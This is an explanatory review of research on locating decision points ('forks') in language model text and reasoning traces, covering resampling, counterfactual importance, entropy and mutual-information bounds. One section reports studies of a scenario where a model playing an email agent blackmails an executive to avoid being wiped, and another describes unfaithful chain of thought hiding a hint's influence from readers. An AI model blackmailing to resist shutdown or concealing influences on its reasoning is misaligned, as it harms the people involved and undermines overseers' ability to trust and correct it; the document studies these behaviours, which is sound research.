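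Across all texts, the correlation between the number of change points and the final survival was close to zero. The team infers that the two detectors find different forks, which is plausible given cases like "plus" and "times". The result is still surprising, because a large jump in o_t requires that fairly probable alternatives would have led elsewhere, and these same alternatives increase the hazard. Texts with sharp change points should therefore tend to have lower survival. Perhaps a base path avoids far more forks than it takes, or perhaps noise obscures one of the two measures. The comparison was between whole texts, so it can't show whether the detectors ever pick out the same token.

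### "Mia Sara" and an open parenthesis

The clearest example comes from a HotpotQA question that depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. In the first part of the text, the most likely final answer is Robin Tunney, which is correct. At position 34, GPT-3.5 writes "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and the outcome distribution immediately collapses to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. GPT-3.5 then places her in a film that she wasn't in, but this second error doesn't affect the answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" produced a completely different outcome distribution.

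In GPT-3.5's solution to a GSM8K problem, the change points are at two open parentheses, which introduce unneeded details such as the unit "(kWh)". At the second one, after "weekly consumption", the most likely answer is $3,528 if the model writes the parenthesis and $504 if it writes "by". The first number is seven times the second, so the choice may determine whether the solution multiplies by the days of the week once more. Both answers are wrong; the correct one, 21, was the most likely at the start of the text but later disappeared. If 21 had already disappeared by the second parenthesis, a search that tracks only the chance of success, such as pivotal token search, would have missed this change.

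A less obscure fork occurs in a physics question from MMLU. GPT-3.5 writes an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then answers 9.8 m/s², the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The distribution over answers had been uncertain for most of the text and collapsed at the token "9". That token was more likely than "8", at 54% to 29%, and across all tasks the team found that change points weren't concentrated at improbable tokens.

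The usual ways of estimating a model's confidence miss such shifts, because each of them looks at only one end of the text. The team tried three:

- They generated 300 complete responses from the prompt and counted the answers.
- They added "Therefore, the answer is" to the finished base path and looked at the probability of the next token.
- They then asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence as a percentage.

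For the question about the actress, the 300 responses favoured Robin Tunney, while the other two methods gave almost 100% to Mia Sara. For the GSM8K problem, most of the responses ended in 21, while the other methods gave nearly 100% to 3,528. Each estimate is right about the point in the text that it measures. Comparing them shows that something changed between those points, but not where it changed or whether the change was sudden. Because the comparison takes little compute, it could be used to choose which texts to map.

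In both cases, greedy decoding also produced a wrong answer, although the right one was the most common among the 300 responses. The method maps only the greedy text, so the path it maps may not lead to the model's most common answer.

Bigelow and colleagues tentatively suggest that people generally have some idea of what they are going to say, whereas language models may decide as they go. Someone who means to say "hotel" and accidentally says "hole" won't usually change their story to match, but a model might. The examples partly support this. Up to position 34, the network's computation is the same whether the next token turns out to be "Mia" or "Robin", so the outcome depends on the random draw (or, in greedy decoding, on the rule of taking the likelier token). The network could still have prepared a continuation for each actress, so forks are evidence only against a single fixed plan.

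If one token can send a model towards a false or harmful response, a safety evaluation that uses only one response per question may miss that response.

### A small test on a reasoning model

GPT-3.5 wrote only short explanations in these experiments. A later, informal experiment looked for similar jumps in a reasoning model, qwen3-vl-30b-a3b-thinking, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It started from reasoning traces that had led to correct answers, cut them after each token, and generated 20 continuations from each cut. It didn't test alternative tokens, so its results correspond to the chance of success along a base path and can't reveal forks that the base path avoided.

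On one anatomy question, the model's accuracy jumped from about 30% to about 80% when the trace correctly located a structure as "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The token "anterior" had a probability of 14%. If the entire rise came from that token, the formula from the discussion of pivotal tokens implies that the alternatives succeeded about 22% of the time on average.

Another trace was about whether some animals were local to the place where archaeologists had found them. Accuracy began at 5% to 15%, rose to between 30% and 50% when the model recalled a study of isotopes in the animals' teeth, and came close to 100% when it recalled the finding that they weren't local. In a third trace, the model's reasoning had little effect on accuracy, but when it guessed "Option H", accuracy rose from around 30% to between 80% and 100% and stayed there. As with the MMLU physics question, the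 outcome was settled when the model named an answer.

With 20 continuations, a single estimate near 50% can easily be off by 20 points. The jumps are more convincing than this suggests, because the new level held for many tokens afterwards. But the experimenter picked these three examples by hand after a coarser scan for interesting traces, so they don't show how common such jumps are. All the traces also ended in a correct answer, so a success rate that began at 30% had to reach 100% somewhere. The examples show that much of this rise can happen within a few words in a reasoning model too.

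Applying the full method to such models would require generating far more tokens. The number grows with roughly the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to test and each continuation is longer. For a trace of 4,200 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, the total would be about 800 million tokens, under the same assumptions that gave 900,000 for a short explanation.

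## From tokens to sentences: resampling reasoning traces, 2025

Cutting a reasoning trace only where sentences begin greatly reduces the compute needed for such a map. The average trace has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each cut takes about 60 million tokens. A full token-by-token analysis takes 800 million, roughly thirteen times as many, even though it samples less than half as many continuations at each position.

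Sentences are also easier to interpret than tokens or paragraphs. A sentence often makes a single point, while a token such as "the" makes none and a paragraph may combine several steps. Researchers can therefore sort sentences by function, such as planning or calculation, and compare how much each kind matters.

Long traces also raise a problem that hardly came up with GPT-3.5's short explanations. In *How does your work differ from Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, a post adapted from their paper, Bogdan and Macar note that reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake. A sentence that looks like a serious mistake may therefore do no lasting harm, and an idea the experimenter removes may reappear a few lines later.

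### Three measures of importance

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that didn't, 20 in total. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling facts, calculating and expressing doubt. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

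The simplest of their measures is forced-answer importance. After each sentence, they interrupt the model with words that introduce a final answer, and they sample that answer 100 times. The score is the KL divergence between the answers before and after the sentence. Earlier researchers had often used forced answers, but this approach gives too low a score to a sentence that starts a long calculation, because the model has to answer before it can do the calculation.

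Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning instead. One set of 100 continuations starts just after sentence S_i, and another starts just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence, T_i, in its place. If A_i stands for the answers with the original sentence and A′_i for the answers without it, then

resampling importance = D_KL[p(A′_i) ‖ p(A_i)]

The trouble is that T_i may be a paraphrase of S_i, in which case the comparison reveals little about the sentence. Counterfactual importance keeps only the continuations in which the replacement has a different meaning:

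counterfactual importance = D_KL[p(A′_i | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A_i)]

The sign ≉ means "not similar to". The team measured similarity with a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8.

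Suppose the model succeeds 70% of the time after a certain sentence. When it rewrites that sentence, 80 of 100 replacements are paraphrases, which also succeed 70% of the time, and the other 20 succeed only 20% of the time. Overall, the rewritten version succeeds 60% of the time. Resampling importance compares 60% with 70%, which gives 0.03 bits. Counterfactual importance leaves out the paraphrases and compares 20% with 70%, which gives 0.77 bits, about 24 times as much. Replacements that keep the original meaning dilute resampling importance, just as a token's near-certainty makes it look unimportant in pivotal token search.

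If paraphrases lead to the same answers as the original sentence, resampling importance can never be larger than counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that resampling importance may *overestimate* the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. That could happen only through sampling noise, or if sentences counted as similar lead to different answers.

The filter can also expose a fork like the one between "plus" and "times" in the first worked example, which comparing adjacent positions would miss. If 95% of continuations add and 5% multiply, the filter isolates the ones that multiply. But 100 continuations would include only about five of these, and the team warns that estimates from fewer than about ten are unreliable.

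### Which kinds of sentence mattered

Calculations had the largest effect when measured with forced answers, but by counterfactual importance they ranked below planning sentences and expressions of doubt, which include backtracking.

These results are consistent. A model forced to answer immediately needs the number that a calculation supplies, so its answer changes once that number appears. But a model that has already chosen a method will usually redo the calculation if it is deleted. Counterfactual importance is better for finding forks because it shows where the model could have gone another way.

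The filter is unlikely to have caused the low rank of calculations. Calculations were among the sentences with the fewest dissimilar replacements, and small samples tend to inflate KL divergence, which should have raised their scores. The team also found the same pattern with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though on the same ten problems.

The ranking may not hold outside mathematics. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied resampling to 18 invented criminal cases in which a model's verdict varied from run to run. In one case, the police find 47 grams of cocaine and the defendant says he bought in bulk for a discount. Most of the influential sentences recalled facts, and few planned or expressed doubt. The study was a five-day training project. The models also spent much of their reasoning on facts, so facts could make up most of the influential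 sentences even if the average fact matters no more than the average plan. Still, it makes sense that a verdict would depend on which evidence the model brings up, while a mathematics problem depends more on the method.

### From 20 bits to 19

One of the ten problems asks how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't counted.

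In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues examine most closely, the model calculates 5 × 4 = 20 in sentence 8, considers whether this always works, and concludes that it does. Its chance of success falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which begins, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". No other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance.

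Converting to decimal works because it avoids the shortcut. The number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it has 19 bits. The model reaches this result in sentence 41, flags the conflict with its earlier figure of 20, and checks its arithmetic. It finally suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

After sentence 12, the model was still unlikely to reach the correct answer, though a reader might pick that sentence as the turning point because it mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. The turn comes at sentence 13, where the model proposes the conversion. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the turn either, because it hasn't yet performed the conversion.

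The published examples include five other sentences the model wrote at this position. "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" led to the right answer, while "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110" led to a wrong one, although it is closer to the actual solution.

Sentence 13 made the right answer much more likely, but the model also had to get the later checks right. The question of whether the number has exactly 20 bits is still open in sentence 72, and the continuations all give 19 only after that. Bogdan and Macar therefore overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write in their post that it determines the content of everything after it.

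The same continuations can show how sentences depend on each other. The team compares how often something similar to a later sentence appears when the model keeps an earlier sentence and when it replaces that sentence with a different one. In another problem, the model has to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It finds 48 fours in the units place, when there are 49, and arrives at a difference of 89 instead of 90. Its next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raises by 32 percentage points the chance that a later sentence proposes going through each step again. The trace still ends in a wrong answer, so expressing doubt can change the reasoning without correcting it.

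### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance guarantees only that the first replacement sentence differs from the original. If a model skips a plan at sentence 13 but proposes it at sentence 15, the answer will probably stay the same, and the plan will look unimportant. The experiment has then measured the effect of delaying the plan by two sentences rather than removing it.

Macar and colleagues, a team that overlaps with that of *Thought Anchors*, addressed this in October 2025 by deleting an idea repeatedly. The procedure is:

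1. Generate a new continuation from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the target.
3. If its similarity is above the threshold, move to that sentence and generate a new continuation from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The number of rounds that the idea survives is the sentence's resilience. The continuations from which it has disappeared then provide a stricter measure, which the team calls counterfactual++ importance:

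counterfactual++ importance = D_KL[p(A′_i | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A_i)]

The only difference from counterfactual importance is that *every* later sentence must differ from the original, where before only the first one had to.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

The team tested these measures on a scenario adapted from research that Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. It learns from the emails that the technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model assigned each response to one of six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

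Models in this scenario often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", but these statements had little measured effect on the blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance couldn't show this because all types of sentence scored about the same. With counterfactual++ importance, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds.

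With two equally likely outcomes, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. These figures are surprisingly small even for a sentence with no effect, since chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 continuations from the same prefix. Perhaps nearly all the continuations ended the same way, or the team pooled its counts before comparing them. The ranking seems more informative than the exact values.

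The high score for planning comes partly from how the measure works. A model that threatens Kyle will almost always have planned the threat in its reasoning, so keeping only the continuations without such a plan removes most of the blackmail, regardless of where the model made its decision. The result shows that planning is a necessary step toward blackmail, but not that the planning sentence is the fork.

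The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because the same selection should have raised it. If statements about survival tend to accompany blackmail, continuations without them should contain less of it, even if the statements themselves have no effect. The labelling model also had to label any sentence that was both a plan and a statement about survival as self-preservation, so that category should have picked up some of the influence of plans. The team also inserted statements about survival into traces and again found almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

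However, this evidence about the sentences doesn't show whether survival is a motive. Even when every statement about survival has been removed, Alex can still read about the wipe in the prompt, and the network may respond to that threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and express a similar reservation about what happens inside the network. They suggest that such statements are rationalizations added afterwards. This is plausible, but a low effect on the outcome doesn't establish it, because the statements could equally be a side effect of whatever produces the blackmail.

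### Sentences that the model wouldn't have written

In earlier studies, researchers often wrote replacement sentences by hand, which is simpler than generating hundreds and filtering them. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy because the model probably wouldn't have written them at that point. A replacement is on-policy if the model generates it from the same prefix.

The team compared off-policy and on-policy insertions in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They tried to discourage the behaviour by inserting a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from traces by another model or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the team sampled many candidates at the chosen position and used embeddings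 to select those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar at the most important positions in a trace and at random ones.

The team also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. There, the differences are much smaller, and in mathematics some of them reverse:

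| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed the plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed the plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

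In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones (65% versus 67% of the time), but they barely changed the blackmail rate. Most of these changes in plan must have faded before the model acted. This fits the explanation in Macar and colleagues' conference slides that an unfamiliar sentence triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites it.

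Another possible explanation is that the on-policy sentences suit their context better. After a sentence about using Kyle's passcode, a resampled objection was "However, that's speculative", which responds to that idea, while a typical handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could appear anywhere. A careful writer might write more fitting ones, and the team tested something close to this by having an AI agent compose sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These also had less effect than resampled sentences.

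The mathematics results suggest that on-policy text doesn't always have an advantage. Macar and colleagues think that a correction to a calculation may depend less on its context than a change of strategy does. For decisions like the one about blackmail, however, an experimenter who tests a fork with handwritten text could easily conclude, wrongly, that there is no fork. Forking Paths Analysis protects against the same error by trying only tokens that are probable under the model.

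### Influence without a turning point

Sentence 13 is a clear turning point, but some influences have no single turning point. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each, they selected one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

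They then copied the beginning of the trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence copied each time. Since the hint is absent, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the copied sentences. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with nothing copied and 30% of the time with the first eight sentences copied, those sentences account for 20 percentage points of the hint's effect.

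In most traces, the share of the hinted answer rose gradually, without a large jump at any one sentence. A companion post on the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, attributes this to small nudges at many points in the trace. For example, a sentence favouring an answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. The hint also seems to make the model reconsider less, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

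If the bias is spread over dozens of reasonable sentences, someone reading the trace to catch hidden influences may have no false step to find. In informal tests for the same post, even leading models that could answer the question on their own often accepted the flawed reasoning.

There are some reasons to be careful about the conclusion. All the traces ended in the hinted answer, so the share of hinted answers had to rise to nearly 100% somewhere, and the authors judged by eye whether it did so gradually. The copied sentences are also off-policy, since a model without the hint might not have written them. According to the team's own findings, such text may influence the model less, which could make a jump smaller. Some sentences also raised the share more than others, and according to the companion post, these tended to be the sentences that the hint had made more likely.

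A later study seems to point the other way. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. They generated 20 continuations per sentence and looked for sentences that changed the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement with the user contained such a sentence, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly. In one example, the user says a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggests a wrong answer to a geology question. The model reasons correctly at first but turns towards the user's answer when it mentions the village.

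However, the overall counts are hard to reconcile with the definition. Duszenko and colleagues report 1,462 sentences that lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 points, in at most 141 traces, an average of at least ten per trace. The share can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it rises in between, yet only 360 sentences raised it by 50 points or more. The software may have compared each prefix with a fixed baseline instead of the previous prefix, and so counted many sentences after a single real drop as turning points. Measurements of the network's internal state in the same study suggest that the tendency to agree builds up gradually.

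*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) raises a different objection to claims about decisive steps. A model that continues from the middle of a trace benefits from the tokens already spent on it, so the fair comparison, on this view, is with a model that restarts from the bare problem with the same total token budget. With this baseline, most of the apparent turning points disappeared. Only one of the 178 cases tested contained a step whose benefit a fresh start couldn't match.

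This is a strong argument against treating a turning point as a rare insight the model needs to solve the problem, but a weaker one against forks. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved each problem in *Thought Anchors* at least a quarter of the time when starting from scratch, so a fresh attempt at the base-16 problem would often reach 19 bits too. Sentence 13 can still be where this particular trace turned away from 20.

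### Many traces, one continuation per sentence

All the experiments so far generate many continuations from a few traces. For the same number of continuations, researchers can instead take many traces and generate one continuation from each sentence. Macar and colleagues did this to study how a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, evaluates job applicants.

The model had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. For each résumé, the team varied only the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, averaging 46% in favour of an interview. They then generated 500 traces for each version and one continuation from the start of every sentence.

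A single continuation says almost nothing about a single sentence, since it ends in either yes or no. But similar sentences recur across hundreds of traces. The team replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then used embeddings to group the sentences of each résumé into clusters. The effect of a cluster is the average change in the share of yes decisions from just before its sentences to just after them:

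Effect(C) = average over sentences *i* in C of [p(yes | text up to *i*) − p(yes | text up to *i* − 1)]

For example, if 300 of 600 continuations end in yes before sentences of a certain kind and 330 of 600 do afterwards, the effect is five percentage points. Because the decision is binary, the team could use this signed difference, which, unlike KL divergence, shows the direction of the effect.

The largest positive effect, 7.5 points, came from a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. The largest negative effect, 5.9 points, came from noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, although 99% of the traces that contained it ended in no, because the outcome is already settled by the time the model writes it. Ranking sentences by their correlation with outcomes would have put this one first.

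The team also used the clusters to study bias, comparing Black women with White men, the two groups whose results differed most. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to push decisions in the direction of the bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate statistical model that didn't use resampling, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions. As with the hints, the bias seems to work through many ordinary remarks that don't mention ethnicity or gender.

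Most of the individual effects are too small to trust. With 500 pairs of continuations, chance alone typically shifts an estimate by about three points, and many of the published effects are between one and two. For one résumé, a sentence beginning "Looking at the skills listed: apple, Art, book" is among the most harmful, at −1.9 points, while another that begins "Looking at his skills listed" and continues with the same words is among the most helpful, at +3.7. Macar and colleagues describe remarks about a candidate being overqualified as harmful, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most helpful sentences for four of the eight résumés.

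The design therefore works best for finding kinds of sentences that have fairly large, consistent effects. It can't locate the fork in a particular trace because it never accurately estimates the outcome distribution at any one position.

### What a sentence can hide

Counterfactual importance, counterfactual++ importance and resilience all use an embedding model to determine which sentences mean the same thing, and the similarity threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Thought Anchors* set it at 0.8, the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different however much the model's wording varied. Macar and colleagues also used the median in the blackmail experiments, but with another embedding model, so "different" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two papers.

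Embeddings can also miss important differences. "So the number has 19 bits" and "So the number has 20 bits" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may well rate them as similar. The filter would then discard the replacement that changes the answer. Conversely, two sentences can state the same plan in such different words that they count as unrelated. Measurements of resilience would then show an idea as having vanished when the model had only rephrased it. Repeating the analysis with a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9, or with a language model as the judge of similarity, would show how much the rankings change.

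Sentences are also long, averaging 29 tokens in these traces, so a high score doesn't show which tokens made the difference. In *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, the informal token-by-token experiment described earlier, accuracy jumped within a phrase that began with "anterior". Resampling by sentence would have detected the jump but not where in the sentence it occurred. It would also miss a drop and a recovery within the same sentence, just as pivotal token search misses shifts that cancel.

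Three of the five alternatives to sentence 13 begin with "Let me try converting the". Two of these continue with "number" and led to the right answer, while the third continues with "first few digits" and led to a wrong one. The choice between "number" and "first" may therefore be a fork, though three continuations are far too few to tell. A token-by-token search of only the most important sentence could determine whether it is. For a 29-token sentence in a trace of average length, Forking Paths Analysis would need about 5.5 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number needed to find the sentence.

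## High entropy proposed as the mark of a fork, June 2025

Measuring token entropy doesn't require the many continuations that all the searches described so far need, because the model already computes a next-token distribution at every position. Software can record the entropy as the model writes. If forks always occurred where entropy is high, a single pass over a 4,200-token trace could replace the 800 million tokens that Forking Paths Analysis would take.

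In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University argued that high-entropy tokens are the forks in a model's reasoning. They suggested that entropy may better reflect how language models work than the criterion used by Lin and colleagues, who judged a token by whether correct answers followed it.

### A million tokens sorted by entropy

The team had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answer the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 1, and collected over a million tokens. Of these, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. These values are probably in nats, which would make 0.672 equal to 0.97 bits. Each token in the top 20% would then be at least about as uncertain as a coin toss between two words.

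Others have since found the same skew. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total entropy. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar long tail in two large collections of mathematical reasoning, where the top 0.5% of tokens have entropies above about 1.55 in one and 1.60 in the other.

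Wang and colleagues then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The highest averages were for words that link steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "define". The lowest were for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The team concluded that high-entropy tokens determine which direction the text takes, while low-entropy tokens continue in that direction.

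The list is suggestive, but it ranks words by average entropy, so it doesn't show what most high-entropy positions look like. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* separates connectives and formatting from all other tokens. In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, the uncertainty was mainly about connectives and formatting at only 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) lists formula fragments such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta" among the high-entropy tokens, alongside "Maybe" and "Wait". High entropy before a square root may reflect a choice between two methods, or between two ways of writing the same number.

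In the worked example from the start, the choice between "Thus" and "So" has an entropy of 1 bit, which puts it in the top fifth, while the choice between "plus" and "times" has only 0.29 bits and falls below the cutoff. The result is the same whether the cutoff is in bits or nats.

### Changing the temperature at some tokens only

To test whether high-entropy tokens act as forks, the team used two temperatures within the same text, one where the entropy exceeded 0.672 and another everywhere else. They held one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured accuracy on the AIME problems.

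Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising the temperature moderately at high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at other tokens did harm and could turn the output into nonsense. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that high-entropy tokens are forks and benefit from even more randomness.

The experiment shows that the choices at high-entropy tokens matter when taken together. But it changes the temperature at a fifth of all tokens at once, so the result could look the same even if only one in fifty of those tokens affected the answer.

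Some of the accuracy lost by raising the temperature at low-entropy tokens may come from forks at those positions, though some surely comes from the nonsense. At "Thus" and "So", temperature has no effect, because dividing two equal scores by the same number leaves them equal. At "plus" and "times", a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "times" from 5% to 19%, which cuts the chance of reaching 21 from 70% to 62%.

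*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a cruder test. Randomly replacing the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5% with the lowest. But a random token in place of a near-certain one is usually an obvious error that a model can correct from context, so the test is weak evidence of what would happen if the model itself chose a plausible alternative there.

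### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In the paper's best-known result, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, updating the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.7% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens, and scored 56.7% instead of 45.6% on AIME 2025. The average gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion one, while training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other models and found a gain of 0.7 points with 7 billion parameters and a loss of 1.4 with 1.5 billion. The results show that high-entropy tokens can provide most of the benefit of training, at least in larger models, but not that these tokens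 decide outcomes. The update to a chosen token's score is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so a near-certain token contributes little to training whether or not its position is a fork. The cutoff would also exclude the choice between "plus" and "times", even in runs where the model chose "times" and failed. Since the team generated no continuations to test individual tokens, the experiment can't show which of them changed an answer.

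### Entropy as a ceiling

Although entropy doesn't measure a token's effect on the answer, it does limit that effect. The relevant quantity is mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning the token reduces the uncertainty about the answer. If *X* is the token the model is about to draw and *A* is the final answer, then

I(X; A) = H(A) − Σ_w p(w) H(A | w)

where H(A) is the entropy of the outcome distribution before the draw and H(A | w) is its entropy after candidate *w*.

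Before "plus" or "times", the answer has a 70% chance of being 21, so its entropy is 0.88 bits. This entropy falls to 0.84 bits after "plus" and 0.56 bits after "times", for a weighted average of 0.83 bits. The token therefore carries about 0.05 bits of information about the answer, though its own entropy is 0.29 bits. The choice between "Thus" and "So" has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the answer, because the chance of 21 is 70% after either word.

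Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

Here H(X) is the token entropy, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the token that remains given only the preceding text and the final answer. H(X | A) can't be negative, so the information the token carries about the answer can't exceed the token entropy. He, Wu and colleagues prove this for the reward in reinforcement learning, and the same proof works for any outcome. They stress that entropy is a ceiling on this information, not an estimate of it.

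A token reaches the ceiling only if you can tell from the outcome which token the model chose. This happens after words like "the answer is", where the next token is the answer. Entropy is then an exact measure, but the fork is already obvious there.

The ceiling is most useful for ruling out positions. Bigelow and colleagues considered only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. On a greedy base path, any position with such an alternative has at least 0.29 bits of entropy, so positions below that can't contain a fork by their definition. Wang and colleagues set their cutoff more than twice as high, and positions with entropy between the two values could still be forks.

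### Rare tokens and the wrong temperature

The ceiling applies to the average over all the tokens the model might draw, so a rare token can exceed it. Choosing "plus" moves the answer distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.003 bits. Choosing "times" moves it by 1.02 bits, more than three times the entropy of the position, but the average is still small because "times" is rare.

The KL divergence for a single token also has a ceiling. If the model chooses a token with probability *p*, no answer can become more than 1/*p* times as likely as it was before, so the KL divergence can't exceed log₂(1/*p*), the token's surprisal. This is 4.32 bits for "times" and 0.07 bits for "plus". Entropy is the average surprisal of the candidates, so averaging this ceiling gives the previous one.

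This makes surprisal the safer screen for finding forks in a text that has already been sampled. A position where the model wrote "times" has unremarkable entropy but high surprisal. Surprisal does not help find forks that the base path avoided, because there the model wrote the expected token, "plus".

The entropy also has to be computed from the distribution that the sampler used. The settings of Bogdan and colleagues (a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95) rule out "times", so the entropy there is zero, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would be 0.29 bits. The higher figure is still a valid upper bound on the information, though a loose one, because lowering the temperature or discarding improbable tokens never raises entropy. But for text sampled at a temperature above 1, entropy computed at 1 would be too low, and the information could exceed it.

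Temperature can also change how positions rank by entropy. The four-word example from the start ("all", "the", "your", "that") has 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1, above the 1 bit for "Thus" and "So". At 0.3 it has 0.98 bits, while "Thus" and "So" still have 1 bit.

### The information budget of a text

The ceiling for one token leaves open how much information about the answer all the tokens carry together. Here the chain rule of information theory helps, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, use to divide the information in a text among its tokens:

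I(X₁, …, X_T; A) = Σ_t I(X_t; A | X₁, …, X_{t−1})

The left side is the information the whole text carries about the answer. Each term on the right is the information about the answer that token *t* adds beyond what the earlier tokens give, averaged over all the texts the model might write. If the text determines the answer, as it does when it ends by stating the answer, no uncertainty remains after the last token, so the left side equals H(A), the entropy of the answer before the model has written anything.

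The information that all the tokens give about A therefore adds up to H(A), which is 0.88 bits in the worked example. The choice between "Thus" and "So" provides none of it and the choice between "plus" and "times" provides 0.05 bits, so the later tokens must provide the remaining 0.83.

We estimate that only a tiny share of the token entropy in real traces can be information about the answer. A question with four options has an answer entropy of at most 2 bits, reached only when the model is equally likely to give each option. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. If we assume 0.3 bits of entropy per token, a trace of that length has about 1,260 bits in total, so at most 0.16% of its entropy can be information about the answer.

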